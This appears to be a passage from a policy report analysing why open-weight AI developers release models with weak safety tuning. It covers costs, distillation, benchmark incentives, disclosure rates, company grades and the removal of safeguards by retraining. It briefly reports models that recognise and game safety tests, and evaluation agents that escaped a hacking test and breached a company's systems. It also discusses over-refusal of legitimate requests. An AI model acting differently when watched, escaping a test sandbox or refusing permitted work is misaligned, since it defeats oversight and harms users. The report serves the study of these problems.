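Zhu and Kang give a far higher figure for human data. They estimate that the 140,000 training samples for MiniMax-M1 would cost $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. This assumes that people labelled every sample at $100 each, which MiniMax may not have paid. Most of the data had nothing to do with safety. The estimate shows why a laboratory might avoid human data in general, but a safety dataset can be much smaller.

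The budget omits salaries, the generation of prompts and answers, and adversarial testing. Labelling 10,000 pairs at Skywork's pace would take about three to five weeks. The team would need a working training process before the labels arrived, because preference data becomes less useful as the model changes.

### Why distillation leaves refusals behind

A laboratory can get much of a stronger model's ability by training on its answers instead of paying people to write them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, although leading laboratories still see human preference data as a competitive advantage.

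In distillation, the developer chooses prompts *x*, collects the stronger model's answers *y*, and adjusts the weaker model to make those answers more probable. The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum covers only the chosen prompts. If they are all about mathematics and programming, the answers contain solutions but no refusals. The stronger model may refuse harmful requests reliably, but the weaker one never sees it do so.

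A model can learn to refuse requests by training on another model's responses, if the prompts led that other model to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, picked up some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Those conversations presumably included some refusals.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 15.5 points higher on reasoning than the Instruct model of the same size, but 35.3 points lower on safety. The distilled models had evidently learned to reason without learning to refuse as reliably as the Instruct models. DeepSeek did not start from the Instruct models, so the results do not show that distillation erased earlier safety tuning.

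DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs had been used to train the distilled models to reason, also generated the answers in STAR-1, the dataset used to repair their safety. Once it was given harmful prompts and a written policy, it could produce answers suitable for training them to refuse. The original distillation probably lacked suitable prompts, which cost very little.

### How far cost explains weak safety tuning

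A laboratory with little money can afford to teach basic refusal. It can generate a few thousand examples with a model, add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to limit over-refusal, and run public tests. It can also start from free data, such as Ai2's set of 262,000 safety examples. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for an assistant that complies with openly harmful requests, unless its developer also lacked the staff time to do this work.

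The same laboratory probably couldn't afford several hundred testers, a $500,000 data contract or specialists in every dangerous field. Cost is therefore a more convincing explanation for poor coverage of biology and cybersecurity, weak refusals in less common languages, and safeguards that fail under sustained attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards fail in this last way, but its developer is not poor, and the lack of a technical solution may matter as much as the cost.

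A developer's wealth also doesn't predict whether it uses safety data. *TuCo* (2025), which studies how fine-tuning changes open models, reports that the Mistral and Vicuna models it examined were fine-tuned only to follow instructions, while Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma were also fine-tuned on safety data. Vicuna came from an academic project, but Mistral is a well-funded company.

These sums are small for larger companies. At $10 each, 10,000 human-labelled safety pairs would cost less than 0.1% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025. DeepSeek built the model that wrote STAR-1's answers, so it could have made a similar dataset before releasing its distilled models. When a well-funded developer skips this work, saving money on data is a less likely reason than saving staff time, avoiding a delay or protecting the model's scores and helpfulness.

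## What benchmarks reward and what developers report

Basic safety tuning is cheap, yet some developers that could easily afford it still release models that rarely refuse. One possible reason is that refusals lower scores on the tests people use to compare models. The clearest documented case is Zephyr-7B-β, a small open-weight assistant from 2023.

### Zephyr and MT-Bench

Hugging Face built Zephyr from a base model by the French company Mistral. It first used supervised fine-tuning on dialogues that ChatGPT generated, then DPO on about 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 ranked. The dialogues carried over some of ChatGPT's caution. According to Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing this "in-built alignment" from the data raised the model's score on the MT-Bench test and made it more helpful. Hugging Face warned in the same passage that the model was likely to produce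 problematic text when prompted to.

Some of what Hugging Face removed was unrelated to safety. Its description of the filtered dialogues mentions replies in which ChatGPT said it had no emotions or opinions, even when the question was purely factual. Removing those would make any assistant more useful.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions in eight subjects, such as writing, mathematics and programming. Each question has a follow-up, so a model gives 160 answers. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and the model's score is the average grade.

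These are ordinary questions that an assistant should answer, so a refusal is almost always a mistake, and a model can't earn points by refusing correctly. Suppose a model's answers usually get an 8 and a refusal gets a 1. Each refusal then lowers the final score by 7/160, or about 0.04 points. Eleven refusals lower it by 0.48, the same as Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 Chat 70B, a much larger model that Meta had hired hundreds of people to attack. The table gives some of the scores on the model card. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the model's answer to a reference model's answer.

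| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.12 | 88.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.36 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.28 |

The three closed models all had safety tuning and scored higher than Zephyr on MT-Bench. Llama 2 also beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. Safety tuning evidently doesn't prevent a high score, though it may lose a small model some points that it can't easily regain elsewhere. The size of the effect on Zephyr is unknown because the card has no score for a version trained on the unfiltered data.

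The card lists nine benchmarks, and none tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Someone comparing Zephyr with its rivals on these scores would have seen the benefit of removing ChatGPT's caution but not the drawback, although the warning was on the same page.

### How voters and judge models treat refusals

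Leaderboards based on human preferences could create a similar incentive. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and found that refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. The disadvantage was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the model explained its refusal in detail. In a related paper, Pasch found that judge models rated ethical refusals more favourably than human voters did, so refusals may do worse on leaderboards that use human votes than on those that use judge models.

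The effect on a model's rating depends on how often it refuses. Arena's ratings follow the rule that a model with a lead of *d* points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose a model wins half its comparisons with an equal rival, then starts refusing 2% of prompts and wins only a tenth of those comparisons. Its overall win rate falls to 49.2%, which lowers its Elo rating by about 6 points. If it refuses 10% of prompts, its win rate falls to 46% and its rating drops by about 28 points. The win rate after a refusal is an assumption, but other low values would give a similar pattern. A model therefore loses little by refusing only the few dangerous prompts, but much more if it often refuses harmless ones.

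Voters therefore mostly punish over-refusal, which developers should reduce anyway. Developers can train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, or remove cautious answers from the training data, as Hugging Face did. The second method is easier, and a leaderboard with few harmful prompts cannot show which one a developer used.

Tülu 3's average score on the other benchmarks did not rise when Ai2 left out the safety data, which is evidence against a large effect on those scores. Most of those benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, where a model rarely has reason to refuse. Safety tuning lowers scores on such tests almost not at all and does not raise them, so a developer that wants a higher score has no reason to remove its safety data or to spend staff time improving it.

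According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, outsiders measure capability openly and continuously on hundreds of public benchmarks, while developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. Capability leaderboards are updated within hours of a release. Some safety rankings are also public. Stanford has run one, HELM Safety, for some time. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also ranks models on six tests of high-risk behaviour, alongside its text and vision rankings.

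Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on December 1, 2026 that is closer to the format people already use to compare capability. It plots the safety scores of 56 models against their intelligence scores. The safety score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight. Four of the five tests are adapted from public ones, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so a developer can't easily dismiss a low score as a difference in values. The project's supporters include Nous Research, whose Hermes 3 often complied with plain harmful requests in Ai2's tests. It is too early to tell whether developers will compete on safety scores as they do on capability.

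Academic researchers may have a similar incentive, if reviewers and readers care more about a new model's accuracy than about its refusals. There is little direct evidence on whether safety results help a paper get accepted or cited, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety tuning

More safety scores would not help much if they only repeated what capability scores already show, and Ren and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks do this. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. They used this combination as a measure of general capability and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it.

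Scores on tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, including TruthfulQA, were closely correlated with capability. So were scores on MT-Bench, which some researchers had used to measure alignment. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that a developer could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

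The argument can be put in terms of the report's comparison between peers. Suppose a model's score on a safety benchmark is

*s* = *a*θ + *t*,

where θ is its capability, *t* is the effect of its safety tuning, and *a* measures how strongly the benchmark depends on capability. If *a* is large, a new model can score higher than an old one with no additional safety tuning. Two capability peers have the same θ, so the difference between their scores is the difference in *t*. The objection is therefore most serious for surveys that average over unmatched models, and less serious for comparisons between peers.

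A safety test that correlates with capability can still be useful, however. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that a disguised request is harmful, and that ability protects people wherever it comes from. The correlation also varies between tests. It appeared in Zhang and colleagues' text benchmarks but hardly at all among Chen and colleagues' agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy.

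Developers' incentives depend more on which tests they report than on how many. A developer can expect its TruthfulQA score to rise with each more capable model, whereas improving a jailbreak-resistance score takes specific work. A developer that reports jailbreak resistance without doing that work may have to publish a poor result.

### What developers publish

Many developers report no safety results. Stanford HAI found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover privacy and fairness as well as safety. It also found that transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. These findings cover frontier models in general, so the lack of reporting is not limited to open-weight developers.

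The most detailed count covers models from nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and September 15, 2026.

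SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that particular model. Of the 31 releases with matched results, only nine had them at or before launch, and the other 22 got them later. The delay matters more for an open-weight model because its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

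The 3.6% is a share of releases, and a company may publish one model in many sizes and versions, so a tiny variant counts as much as a flagship. A company that tested one model in a family of ten and published the result would score 10%, even if the other nine had the same safety tuning. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis's figures can't show whether open-weight developers disclose less than closed ones, because several of the nine companies sell closed models too and SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way.

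### Two attempts to grade companies

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from model cards, research papers, policies, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and could choose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

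| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
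| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The top three companies in the ranking all keep their strongest models closed, but keeping the weights private is evidently not enough to earn a good grade. xAI, whose leading models are also closed, failed and ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba, two developers of open-weight models. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI regulation of the regions covered.

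The column for current harms is the most relevant to safety tuning, because four of its nine indicators are safety benchmark scores. Z.ai and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this column, but got an F against a C+ in risk assessment. Much of their low overall grade therefore reflects a lack of documents, outside tests and procedures more than the measured behaviour of their models. The comparison is rough, since the current harms column also covers watermarks, privacy and military contracts. Mistral's position has more to do with behaviour, because the institute also told it to improve its weak benchmark results. Mistral Large 2 also did badly in Cisco's tests with long conversations.

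The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also received the five highest scores. Companies that do more safety work may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice using public evidence.

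In a narrower assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve documents would have scored 54%, so impossibly high standards don't fully explain the low scores.

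xAI, whose models are closed, scored 16%, the same as NVIDIA, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks but 5% for treating them, the lowest treatment score of the twelve companies. Treatment includes safety tuning, filters and protection of the weights. Meta, then best known for its open-weight Llama models, scored 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind.

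Developers of open-weight models are more common among the companies without a framework than among the twelve with one. Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 01.AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection AI promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. The first five have released open-weight models, while Inflection AI is known for a closed one. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither made the promise nor published a framework.

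A framework is still only indirect evidence about safety tuning. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. These documents also deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and contain little about how a model responds to a request for a threatening letter. The two assessments are not fully independent either, because the index's grades for safety frameworks use indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

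### Work not done, not reported or not informative

A missing or reassuring safety result can have several explanations, and few developers say explicitly that they did not do safety tuning. Hugging Face did so for Zephyr, stating that it had not trained the model on human preferences for safety or deployed it with a filter on its answers. For other models, outsiders usually have to infer the absence of safety tuning from the model's behaviour.

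In other cases, someone tested the models but did not report the results in a usable form. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that Chinese companies may have tested their models privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous, so users often can't tell which models are risky.

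Unreported safety results are less of an obstacle with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because outsiders can run the tests themselves. CAISI recorded refusals from GLM-5.2, which showed that Z.ai had done some safety tuning. Z.ai had published no safety framework, so its documents would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

A developer may also report results on a test that is too easy to be useful. XSTest, which Ai2 used for Tülu 3, is one example. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* lists it as saturated, which means that too many models do well for the test to separate them. It has 450 prompts. If one model handles 97% of them correctly and another 98%, the standard error of the difference is

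√(0.97 × 0.03/450 + 0.98 × 0.02/450) ≈ 0.010,

or about one percentage point, which is as large as the difference itself. The data behind that listing come from HELM Safety, one of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index.

The difficulty of a safety test also depends on whether the tester tries to get past the model's refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, looked very safe on direct requests but very unsafe once testers attacked its safeguards. A developer that published only the direct-request results would be reporting accurately but omitting most of what a buyer needs to know.

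Models can also make a test uninformative by behaving differently when they recognize it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A good score from such a model, whether open-weight or closed, may describe its behaviour in tests better than its behaviour in use.

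### What documents can show about motive

Published documents can show what a developer released and promised, and when, but they seldom show why it did less safety tuning. Even the Zephyr card leaves the reason unclear. Hugging Face reported there that removing the data's alignment improved the model's MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. MT-Bench measures helpfulness, so either a desire to help users or a desire for a higher ranking could have been enough to motivate the decision.

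xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. The documents do not show whether xAI adjusted its rules to fit its product or had come to think the limits were badly chosen.

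Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and the content models produce. A laboratory that aimed only to comply would therefore have more reason to focus safety training on forbidden content than on biology or exploit development, which would fit GLM-5.2's results. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on computing chips leave less capacity for safety tests. That may be true, but Chinese companies want those limits lifted, so the argument also serves their interests.

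Closed developers face benchmark incentives too, which further weakens those incentives as an explanation for the safety gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete on the same leaderboards as Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Future of Life Institute used Arena's rankings to help choose which companies to grade. If lost points were enough to discourage safety tuning, the companies at the top of those rankings should have cut it as well. Benchmarks can explain why a developer with no other reason to do safety tuning would leave it out, but the difference between open-weight and closed developers must come largely from those other reasons, such as customers who demand safeguards, the risk of lawsuits, or a company's own view of what its models should refuse.

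## The reasons developers give for releasing with little safety tuning

The first widely used open-weight assistants had weak safeguards because their makers meant them for research. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of base models, under a noncommercial licence to researchers who applied for access. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. The next month, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant called Alpaca. They limited it to academic research, partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures. Stanford put a content filter on its online demonstration, but anyone who rebuilt the model from the published data and code ran it without the filter.

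In September 2023 Mistral released Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use as well as research. Its announcement described the accompanying assistant as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanisms and invited the community to help develop guardrails. Mistral's technical report, published in October, offered a partial remedy, a standing instruction (system prompt) that deployers could add before the user's messages. With this prompt, the assistant declined all 175 harmful requests in Mistral's own test, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.58.

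DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. DeepSeek also expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. The MIT licence has no list of forbidden uses, unlike the licence for DeepSeek's previous model, V3. A model with a permissive licence can still be carefully tuned for safety, as OpenAI's gpt-oss was when it was later released under Apache 2.0. Not every developer took Mistral's approach either, and Meta had put Llama 2 through its large safety programme two months before Mistral 7B appeared. But by 2025 a developer could release a capable assistant for any purpose, with few safeguards, and expect little criticism from the people who downloaded it.

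### What presses on a company with its own service

A company that runs a model as a service has a continuing relationship with its users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. OpenAI held the conversations and the account, and could change the model's behaviour, so it could hardly argue that it had no control over the matter. Business customers add to the pressure. A bank can ask for safeguards before it signs a contract to use a closed model in customer service, and can leave if the model's answers embarrass it.

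People who download weights usually don't sign or pay for anything. The MIT and Apache licences provide the model "as is", without a warranty, and disclaim liability for damage from its use. Courts may not always accept such a disclaimer, but a victim would first have to show which model produced the harmful answer and who had modified that model.

Many open-weight developers also sell access to their models, so they face both situations. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one. Moonshot evidently thought a filter was worth running on the service that carried its own name. A filter is an easy response to the pressures on a host, because the company can adjust it in an afternoon without retraining the model. But the filter is not released with the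 weights, so a developer can satisfy its own customers and still release a poorly protected model.

These pressures do not guarantee good safeguards, as xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute showed.

### Leaving safeguards to deployers

Mistral's invitation to the community rests on the reasonable argument that whoever deploys a model should choose its safeguards. The deployer knows whether the users are children, nurses or security engineers, and a single refusal policy cannot suit them all. OpenAI took a similar view of gpt-oss, although it also trained the model to refuse some requests. Some deployers have legal reasons to take care. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger.

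There is little evidence that deployers add safeguards. Agarwal's audit shows that at least one commercial host offered a leading open-weight model without a filter. It cannot show how much difference the filter made, because the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other host's. The audit also covers only two hosts. Some businesses that rent a model from an unfiltered host will add their own filter, but good figures on how many do are scarce.

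The argument for leaving safeguards to the deployer fails when a person runs the model at home, because the user is then also the deployer. A user with bad intentions would have to choose to filter their own requests.

The argument for leaving safety policy to deployers is stronger for some requests than others. A developer could reasonably let deployers decide how to handle dual-use biology, because a laboratory and a homework service need different policies. But almost no deployer wants a model that helps write a threatening letter or build a bomb, so the developer could train those refusals once and spare thousands of deployers the work. The few deployers that need an exception can make it themselves.

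### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing, so a developer may see little point in teaching it to refuse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing their safeguards. They call the difference between the two states of one model the "safety gap". "Removal gap" is a clearer name, because "safety gap" could also mean the difference between an open-weight model and its closed peer.

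They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they used 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded the share that each model answered. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and computing. They then multiplied the two:

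*D* = *A* × *C*,

where *A* is the share of knowledge questions a model gets right, *C* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and *D* stands for its effective dangerous capability. The removal gap is *D* after removal minus *D* before.

As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. After Meta's safety tuning was removed, they complied with up to 95%. Their knowledge hardly changed, so the tuning had trained them to refuse without removing the underlying knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often than the others even as released.

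Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If removal raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the large one. The gap widens with size because larger models are more accurate, while most models, as released, refuse about equally well. This calculation probably understates the widening, because each question has four options and random guessing would get 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, (*A* − 0.25)/0.75, the two models score 0.40 and 0.80, and the large model's gap is twice the small one's.

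Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen models. One of their two techniques for removing safeguards made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage to larger models. The other had almost no effect on quality, so someone can remove the safeguards without making the model much worse.

The measure *D* may overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may do badly when someone asks it for working instructions. Both families date from 2024 and had ordinary safety training, so the results do not cover models whose developers tried to make the safeguards hard to remove. However, Dombrowski and colleagues note that other researchers have found such protections fairly brittle.

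The experiment supports the claim that refusals will not stop a determined person. Whether that makes safety tuning pointless depends on the share of harmful requests, *q*, that go to altered copies. If a tuned model complies with 5% of harmful requests as released, and an altered or untuned one complies with 95%, then safety tuning prevents harmful answers to 0.90 × (1 − *q*) of all harmful requests. That is 72% of them if a fifth go to altered copies, and 18% if four-fifths do. This calculation treats all requests as equally harmful, but the people most willing to alter a model may also do the most damage with it.

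The usual reply to the removal argument is that most people use a model as its developer released it. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, offers weak support for this. It showed 410,074 downloads in a month but listed only three versions that other people had retrained, along with 37 compressed ones. The count misses private retrained copies, and a single altered copy can serve many users. GLM-5.3 is also too big for most hobbyists. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from a German AI site, gives the minimum for running it as 217 GB. Smaller models are much easier to retrain, and most of the evidence of tampering, such as Casper and colleagues' count of altered models, covers more than a single model's page.

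Safety tuning also protects people who would never remove it, so the argument that it can be removed does not apply to them. A teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to have retrained it first. An attacker who tries to hijack an agent by email has no access to its weights, and the agent's owner wants the safeguards to work.

A developer that took the argument seriously would at least test its model with the safeguards removed, because that is the version a determined attacker will use. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers did this. Meta had published no figures for dangerous capabilities in Llama. Alibaba's short safety test of Qwen 2.5 covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, apparently without any attempt to get past the refusals. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. OpenAI ran such a test the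 next month. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it and tested the result.

### Models for research

Some research needs a model that does not refuse. A team building a phishing detector needs thousands of phishing emails, and a team studying how refusal works needs models that do not refuse for comparison. Security teams can face the same problem under time pressure. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems, American models refused to help. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the intruders were OpenAI evaluation agents that had escaped from a hacking test.

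Base models meet some of the need for models with little safety tuning, and publishing one alongside a safety-tuned assistant takes the developer little extra work. But base models follow instructions poorly, so they are bad substitutes in research on agents or long conversations. Fully open models offer more choice. Researchers can pick a checkpoint from any stage of training, or repeat the training without the safety data, as Ai2 did with Tülu 3.

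Some researchers can get the models they need through gated access. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before they can use the models most capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Gating works better for established organizations than for a student, a small company or someone in an excluded country. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them altogether. A researcher abroad who had built a project on that model would have had to start again. If a developer instead gives approved users the weights, a single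 leak makes them public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

The case for releasing an assistant with little safety tuning is weaker than the case for having non-refusing models at all. If safeguards are as easy to remove as the removal argument claims, qualified researchers can remove them from a tuned model, and with one of FAR.AI's two techniques they would lose almost no quality. The removal argument therefore weakens the argument that researchers need a release with little tuning. A developer could publish the tuned assistant as the default and offer a clearly labelled version without refusals to researchers who apply. This would exclude some people and require staff to read the applications, but the least protected version would not be the default.

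Over-refusal is a more reasonable complaint about safety tuning. Hugging Face needed a model that could recognize an investigation of an attack as legitimate, but it didn't need one that would help anyone with anything. More safety tuning, done carefully, might have met that need as well as less tuning did.

### Competition and national rules

Chinese developers have presented openness as an answer to American restrictions. On June 13, 2026, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 under the heading "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". The announcement came one day after the American restriction on Anthropic's models and, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), before the weights or any benchmark results were public. In the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes, Z.ai promises an MIT licence with "no regional limits". Customers who fear losing access to an American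 model have a reason to prefer one that nobody can withdraw.

This competition explains why a company would release weights and do so quickly, but it is a less direct reason to skip safety tuning. A quick release leaves less time for testing, and a model that seldom refuses may attract users whose requests American models have refused. However, safety tuning would not make an openly licensed model any easier for a foreign government to withdraw.

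National rules could influence which risks a developer focuses on. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A 2024 technical document sets out tests for applying the rules and lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. A company that trained its model only to pass these tests would have little reason to cover pathogens or exploits.

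DeepSeek-R1 avoided many questions about Chinese politics even when people ran it on their own computers, so some of the training to avoid them is in the weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer these questions. DeepSeek therefore trained some kinds of refusal with care, though not the kinds that American testers measure.

Chinese policy also addresses catastrophic misuse. The same 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, although it sets no test for either. A national AI safety framework, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, lists similar dangers but is not binding. The rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not directly govern a model file downloaded in another country.

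Chinese developers behave differently from one another under the same rules, which is a more serious difficulty for explaining weak safety tuning by national regulation. GLM-5.2 was more cautious about biology than its Chinese rivals in CAISI's tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all direct requests for help with attacks. Mistral, which has never had to satisfy Chinese regulators, still ranked below the Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. National rules may explain why some Chinese models have strong political refusals. They explain weak refusals on other topics only if the developer does no more than the law requires, which is the company's own choice.

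### Z.ai's two-week delay

Two Chinese companies departed from the usual practice in 2026. The first, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that this was the first time, to their knowledge, a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

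Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected" during post-training. This was only partly a surprise, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding them, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. Its ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose far more. Its ExploitBench score went from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym's 869 tasks it solved within two hours went from 29 to 105. The best closed models in Z.ai's comparison still scored much higher on both exploit benchmarks.

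The delay did Z.ai little harm. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through its subscriptions and paid service, so for two weeks the company was the main seller of a model that rivals would later host too. It had also promised selected security partners early access in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence before those of the larger model. KIberblick reports that the larger model's weights went public on August 28 under a different licence.

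There is less evidence of what the delay achieved. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and it still failed in most of Fasano and colleagues' tests of the released model. Nobody outside the company published a test of the model as it stood on August 14, so the two weeks may have improved its refusals somewhat. The model card includes no safety results from either date.

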